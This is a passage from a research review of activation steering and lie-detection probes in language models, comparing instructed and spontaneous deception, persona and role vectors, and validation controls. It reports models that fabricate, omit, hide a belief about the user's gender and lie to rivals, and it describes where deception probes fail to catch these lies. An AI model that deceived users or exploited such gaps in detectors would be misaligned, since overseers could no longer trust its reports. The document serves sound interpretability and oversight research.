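| Motive to lie | Towards lying | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Motive to lie | Towards lying | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to lie | Away from lying | Fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Told to lie | Away from lying | Omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
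| Told to be honest | Towards lying | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Told to be honest | Towards lying | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The instructed direction had the larger effect in six of the eight rows. Both exceptions are for omission on prompts with only a motive to lie, the most common kind of spontaneous deception in this experiment. Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham also looked separately at the scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated. Steering away from fabrication made 97% of these responses honest with the instructed direction and 86% with the spontaneous one, compared with 35% for random directions. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just 29 scenarios, so the difference between the instructed and spontaneous directions may be only three responses.

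A direction from a requested performance can therefore control a model well even though similar data gives a worse detector. However, the two uses involved different vectors. The steering directions were differences between averages at the last prompt token, while the best detector of spontaneous lies was a classifier trained on response tokens.

One possible explanation is that adding the instructed direction works like adding the instruction. Pushing the model towards deception would resemble telling it to deceive, and pushing it away would resemble telling it to be honest, since the honesty instruction was the other side of the contrast. A model that follows instructions well would respond strongly to both. When used as a detector, the same direction would have less to detect if the model lies without having read such an instruction. Luikham's similar but less specific explanation is that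 instructed deception is more explicit and "loud" inside the model.

These results come from a single model and scenarios whose realism nobody has confirmed. Luikham also planned to study misleading, technically true statements but had difficulty getting the model to produce them spontaneously.

### Whether the lies are comparable

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much larger gap than Luikham's. The researchers compared each deceptive response with a truthful response to the same question and measured how often the detector gave the deceptive one a higher score. The figure was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies, but for spontaneous lies it was 0.54 to 0.61 in an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.53 to 0.72 in a 70-billion-parameter one. At the threshold they would use in practice, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller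 model and 2% in the larger.

They don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. That may also be why Luikham's gap was smaller, since Luikham's judge had to be able to classify each lie as a fabrication or an omission. An instructed lie is usually blatant, because the model is following an instruction. If a detector misses subtle lies, it will miss more spontaneous lies than instructed ones, even if the model represents both kinds in the same way.

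An experiment by Cooney and colleagues shows how easily the kind of lie can be confused with its cause. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 versions that hide various behaviours and beliefs. One version assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on a broad set of instructed lies and 0.52 on the models trained to lie.

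The probe apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie whether a prompt or training had caused it, since it also did no better than chance on an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B prompted to keep the same secret about gender. Its failure on the trained models is therefore weak evidence that detection doesn't transfer from instructed lies to trained ones. Another probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", gives better evidence that training matters. It scored 0.85 on the instructed version of the secret, but its median for the trained models was only 0.65. However, the trained models learned from responses written under a prompt describing the secret, so their lies may still resemble instructed ones.

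In Jayabahu's experiment, some models learned through rewards to give a secret value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, while others were instructed to do so. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true value from conversations with allies, then tested it on conversations with rivals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.000 for the reward-trained model, meaning that it ranked the answers in exactly the wrong order, and at least 0.985 for the instructed model. This difference disappeared after better matching.

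But the instructed Llama also lied less reliably, deceiving rivals only 73.5% of the time and answering allies correctly 90.2% of the time. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both versions always lied to rivals and always told allies the truth. The AUROC was 0.000 for both versions in every pair. This suggests that the original difference came from how consistently the models lied. It doesn't prove that instructed and reward-trained deception are the same inside a model, and one-digit answers in a game are very different from a misleading safety report. Luikham did not match the two datasets for how blatant or complete the lies were, so differences in the lies may also explain part of the asymmetry in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

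## Whether successful steering shows that the concept was measured

The directions Luikham extracted from instructed lies were usually better for steering, while probes trained on spontaneous lies were better detectors. A direction can therefore pass a steering test and still be a poor measure of the trait. Yet researchers usually validate a direction by steering with it and checking that the trait appears.

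### What the steering test can establish

The main argument for the steering test is that it is causal, whereas a probe can predict a trait from activity that merely accompanies it. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained probes for eagerness to use tools and for risk calibration in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B acting as an agent. The probes were about equally accurate, with $R^2$ values of 0.792 and 0.795, but steering with the tool-use direction made the model use more tools, while steering with the risk direction only made it less active.

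However, a vector can cause a trait to appear without representing only that trait. In the three-axis example, (1, 1, 0) contains as much acting as malice, but it would still push a model towards malice. Even a direction that only moved the model away from the default assistant might raise the score for evil, because the model may become ruder and more reckless as a result. Venkatesh and Kurapath make the related point that many different vectors can have nearly the same effect on behaviour.

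Failed steering is also ambiguous, because it can fail when the concept is present. Billa found that a nonlinear probe could decode five factual concepts from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, while the model's own output layer could decode none of them. Steering with a difference between average activations fails in such cases. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes a similar problem with mathematical concepts, whose vectors steer the model only within a narrow range of strengths. It calls steering "at best a weak validation" of these vectors.

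The result can also depend on the choice of layer and strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris. With one fixed setting, 25% to 88% of the concepts passed their test, depending on the model. When they chose the setting using other concepts, 71% to 100% passed.

The vector that steers best is also not necessarily the best measure of the concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares "function vectors" with "concept vectors", which come from different sets of attention heads. The function vectors had larger steering effects, but the concept vectors were more stable when extracted from French or multiple-choice prompts and used on a different format.

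### Construct validity

Psychologists have a similar problem with anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire should correlate with other measures of anxiety, such as a clinician's rating, and less strongly with measures of other things, such as tiredness. If the scores correlate equally well with everything, the questionnaire may measure only general unhappiness.

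By this standard, an evil vector should give high scores to malice whether the model acts it out, reads about it or shows it unprompted. It should give lower scores to rudeness and to playing a harmless pirate. A steering test whose judge scores only evil checks very little of this.

Sun and Zhang also compared the judge's ratings with the model's choices in games and with projections onto the vector. But the projections are weak evidence when the model is being steered, because adding a vector to an activation automatically raises its projection onto that vector.

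Yap's experiment shows why researchers should also measure traits they did not intend to change. It covered five traits in 50 agent scenarios, where the model could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. The autonomy vector cut these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The tool-use vector also reduced questions, and so did the deference vector, which made the model act more independently. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly changed how far the model acts alone instead of deferring to the user. The vectors came from prompts the model only had to read, so a vector can mix traits even when the model does not role-play.

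Feng and colleagues report a better result for two overlapping personality vectors, "nervous" and "careless", whose correlation was 0.601. Steering with the nervous vector increased nervousness more than carelessness. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a more open-ended check, in which a judge compares steered and unsteered answers and names the most prominent concept that steering added. For an evil vector, this judge could answer "theatrical" or "hostile", while a judge asked only for an evil score could not.

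### Occupational role vectors

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues applied construct validity to role-play. They extracted vectors for six occupational roles from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the others' fields, so a lawyer also answered a cashier's questions. This makes a "lawyer" vector less likely to represent only legal topics.

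GPT-4.1-mini scored how well each answer expressed the role, from 0 to 3, and the researchers kept coherent answers that scored at least 2. For each answer they kept, they subtracted the model's activations when it answered the same question under its default prompt. They then gave the role's own field and the other fields equal weight. They repeated the extraction 30 times.

The resulting vectors were stable. Averages from two random halves of the extractions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, and every extraction was closest to the average for its own role. The angle between the vectors for the mergers lawyer and the professor of corporate law was about 50 degrees in Qwen and 37 degrees in Llama.

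A further check compared each role's vector from its own field with vectors from other fields. In Qwen, the average cosine was 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. In Llama, the averages were 0.77 and 0.55. Construct validity requires this higher similarity for the same role, but the pattern didn't always hold. Llama's cashier vectors from other fields were often closer to another role's vector than to the cashier's own.

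Steering gave very different results in the two models. In Qwen, steering raised the share of coherent answers that fully expressed the role from 9.3% to 32.0%, while random vectors of the same size had no clear effect. A judge asked to pick which of the six roles an answer sounded like chose the intended one 36.9% of the time, up from 17.0% without steering. Scores for the intended role also rose much more than scores for the other five, so the vector did more than make the model generally more professional. Steering still did no better than prompting for the role.

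In Llama, the best gain was only 7 percentage points, and it appeared only when the model always chose the most likely next token. The researchers tried 103 combinations of layers and strengths, and none raised the average role score above the unsteered level. A vector for answering in French, built in the same way, gave good French in Qwen but never coherent French in Llama. Llama's role vectors therefore passed the tests on activations and mostly failed the test on behaviour. (The failure may be due to this particular set-up, since the original persona-vector experiments did steer the same Llama model.)

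The study also measured what the six roles have in common. If $\bar v$ is the average of the six role vectors, each vector $v_r$ splits into two parts:

$$v_r = \frac{\langle v_r,\bar v\rangle}{\lVert\bar v\rVert^2}\,\bar v \;+\; v_r^{\text{specific}}$$

The shared part accounted for 36% to 76% of the squared length of Qwen's vectors and 65% to 84% of Llama's. For six unrelated vectors of equal length, it would account for only about 17%, all of it from each vector's own contribution to the average. The researchers think the shared part may reflect a general shift that comes with adopting any role.

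Steering Qwen with the whole vector raised the success rate by 22.8 percentage points. The role-specific part alone raised it by 16.9 points and the shared part by 4.4, compared with 2.4 for a random vector. This is good evidence that a general role-play direction would fail a steering test for a particular role. But the whole vector passed even though much of it was the shared part. The shared part has little effect on steering, but it still contributes fully to the score when a researcher uses the vector to score new text.

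The six roles were all harmless occupations, so the experiment can't show how much of an evil vector is shared with other roles. The roles may also share real content, such as being an adult with a job, and subtracting their average removes that content along with any acting.

### Whether separation predicts steering

A researcher might be able to judge a vector before steering with it by measuring how far apart the two prompt conditions are. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about this, though they measured quite different things. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relation between the gap and steering success across 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found strong correlations in six models.

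| | Bas and Novak | Bhattarai and Alhanai |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B | Six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Contrast | Prompts for the behaviour or for its opposite or absence | The same question with a desired or undesired answer supplied |
| Separation | Unscaled gap between the two conditions | Gap relative to the spread within each condition |
| Steering success | Judge's trait score for free text | How quickly preference for the desired answer rises with steering strength |
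| Data points | 50 behaviours at one layer | 38 datasets at many layers |
| Correlation | −0.045 | 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model |

Bas and Novak first describe their gap as the mean difference in activations, but in their list of statistical tests they call it the difference in trait expression between the two sets of examples. The second description fits their numbers better. A regression slope of −0.055 and a correlation of −0.045 imply that the gap varied across behaviours about 0.8 times as much as the steering scores did. Those scores are out of 100, and even the averages for whole categories of behaviour ranged from 51.4 to 90.8. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues put the typical length of an activation in the instruct version of this model at only about 8 at layer 12, so gaps between activations could hardly vary by the 10 points or more that these figures imply.

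If this is right, Bas and Novak tested something close to role-play ability when they checked whether vectors steer better if the model acts out the two prompts more distinctly. They found no sign of this, which fits the precondition view. But with 50 behaviours, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a modest relationship is still possible. They also measured success by the final trait score rather than the increase, so a trait the model already shows can score highly even if steering adds nothing. Much of the steered text was also poor, with an average coherence of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

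Bhattarai and Alhanai's best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the gap between the average activations for desired and undesired answers, and the denominator is the total variance within the two sets. Two traits can have equally large gaps but very different ratios if the examples of one are much more scattered, which is one way both findings can hold.

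Part of the correlation between the ratio and steering may be automatic. Steering used multiples of $\mu$ without rescaling it, so a longer $\mu$ gives a larger push at each step, and the same length appears in the numerator of the ratio. But length can't easily explain the whole correlation, because in most models the full ratio predicted steering better than its numerator did. The average cosine between $\mu$ and the individual differences, which doesn't depend on the length of $\mu$, also correlated with steering at 0.63 to 0.82.

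Success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text either. Raj chose steering settings on multiple-choice questions, then had a judge score open-ended answers from 0 to 4. Steering changed the sycophancy score as intended, lowering it from 2.29 to 1.35 or raising it to 2.77. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Separation may therefore predict the outcome that Bhattarai and Alhanai measured but not the one that Bas and Novak measured.

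Even a reliable correlation would not show that a vector represents only the concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known concept direction and found that the ratio tracked how well $\mu$ recovered it, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the other features in these data varied at random, whereas acting in the persona pipeline differs systematically between the two conditions. If the conditions differ by $\delta$ along a concept axis and by the same amount along an acting axis at right angles to it, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is $2\delta^2$, compared with $\delta^2$ without the acting difference. The ratio then doubles if the variance stays the same, while the cosine with the concept falls from 1 to 0.71. More consistent acting would also raise the ratio, making the vector look better.

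*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines in more detail which datasets produce reliable vectors. Braun extracted vectors for 36 behaviours from Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering worked best when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and when the positive and negative activations overlapped little along the vector. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets.

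Braun also compared seven kinds of extraction prompt, some of which instructed the model to show the behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had average cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they steered about equally well. When the prompts contained instructions and no supplied answer, vectors from only ten pairs were almost identical to the final vectors for most datasets. The instruction probably made the differences within pairs consistent, because its wording was much the same in every pair. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. Consistency can therefore help identify steerable behaviours, but it can also come from the prompt.

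### Controls that could separate the concept from the performance

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examines how much the common controls for steering can show. The table lists those controls and others that relate more directly to role-play.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal size | Any push of that size would work | Moskvoretskii and colleagues; Luikham; Raj; Sampedro Mazon and colleagues; Luo and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
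| Shuffled labels | The effect comes from the examples whichever way they are labelled | Moskvoretskii and colleagues; Raj; Luo and colleagues |
| Acting in both prompts | Only one side of the contrast contains acting | Moskvoretskii and colleagues; partly Wu and Henriksson |
| Role-play direction measured and removed | The effect depends on what all roles share | Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, for occupations |
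| Unprompted behaviour kept for testing | The vector responds only to an instruction | Luikham and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for deception |

Random vectors are a weak comparison because they are almost always nearly perpendicular to the real vector. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a task vector had an effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, against 0.175 for a random vector. But three non-random comparison vectors had even larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665, so the effect was not specific to the task vector. In a Llama model, the task vector had a clearly larger effect than all four comparison vectors. For an evil vector, the useful comparisons would be vectors for a rude character, a harmless pirate and a dramatic storyteller.

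Wu and colleagues used a stricter version of this idea for concepts. Their Paris vector had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, their Tokyo vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither. A similar test could require an evil vector to increase malice more than rudeness, and a rudeness vector to increase rudeness more than malice.

Shuffled labels have a less obvious weakness. The researcher randomly swaps the two sides of each pair, averages the differences again, and rescales the result to a comparable strength. If all the differences were identical, the average would shrink but still lie on the original line, and rescaling would restore the original vector or its exact opposite. Real differences vary, but Luo and colleagues show that the problem remains. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the direction of the average difference,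 the cosine between a shuffled vector and the real one has a standard deviation of roughly

$$A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i^\top u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them doesn't automatically help.

They tested this with a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. None of 320 random vectors matched its effect, but four of 320 shuffled ones exceeded it, so the vector failed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. All four had a cosine above 0.80 with the real vector, so they were closer to copies than to independent alternatives. About a quarter of all the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5. Shuffled vectors are about as likely to point backwards as forwards, so their average effect can be near zero even when individual ones steer strongly. Raj's comparison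 of averages (0.124 for the real vectors and almost nothing for the shuffled ones) is therefore less informative than it looks.

Neither control separates the concept from the performance, but a contrast in which the model plays a role on both sides could. Wu and Henriksson's evil and good prompts do this only partly, because "good" is so close to the default assistant. A cruel pirate and a kind pirate would be better matched. The researcher could then project harmless performances and ordinary assistant answers onto the vector. If the acting has cancelled out, the two should score about the same.

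Removing a measured role-play direction $a$ from a vector $v$ uses the same arithmetic as the split between shared and role-specific parts:

$$v' = v - \frac{\langle v,a\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a$$

Removing $a$ can help even if it is measured imperfectly. Suppose the measured direction is (0.3, 1, 0) because some of the roles used to find it were malicious. Removing it from (1, 1, 0) gives about (0.64, −0.19, 0), which raises the cosine with malice from 0.71 to 0.96. The harmless pirate now scores slightly below zero, so this is a slight overcorrection.

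Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is an obvious candidate for $a$, although they compared it with trait vectors without removing it from those vectors. Removing $a$ might also discard part of a trait that the assistant really has, such as transparency. Building $a$ from harmless roles that match the assistant in honesty and kindness would avoid some of this problem.

The most direct control is to test the vector on behaviour that nobody requested. For lying, this means checking whether, without steering, spontaneous lies score higher on the vector than honest answers in the same situations. Reducing the lies by steering is not enough on its own, because the vector may work like an instruction to be honest. For malice, the test would require a collection of unprompted malicious responses, matched with harmless ones on the same topics and in an equally hostile tone.
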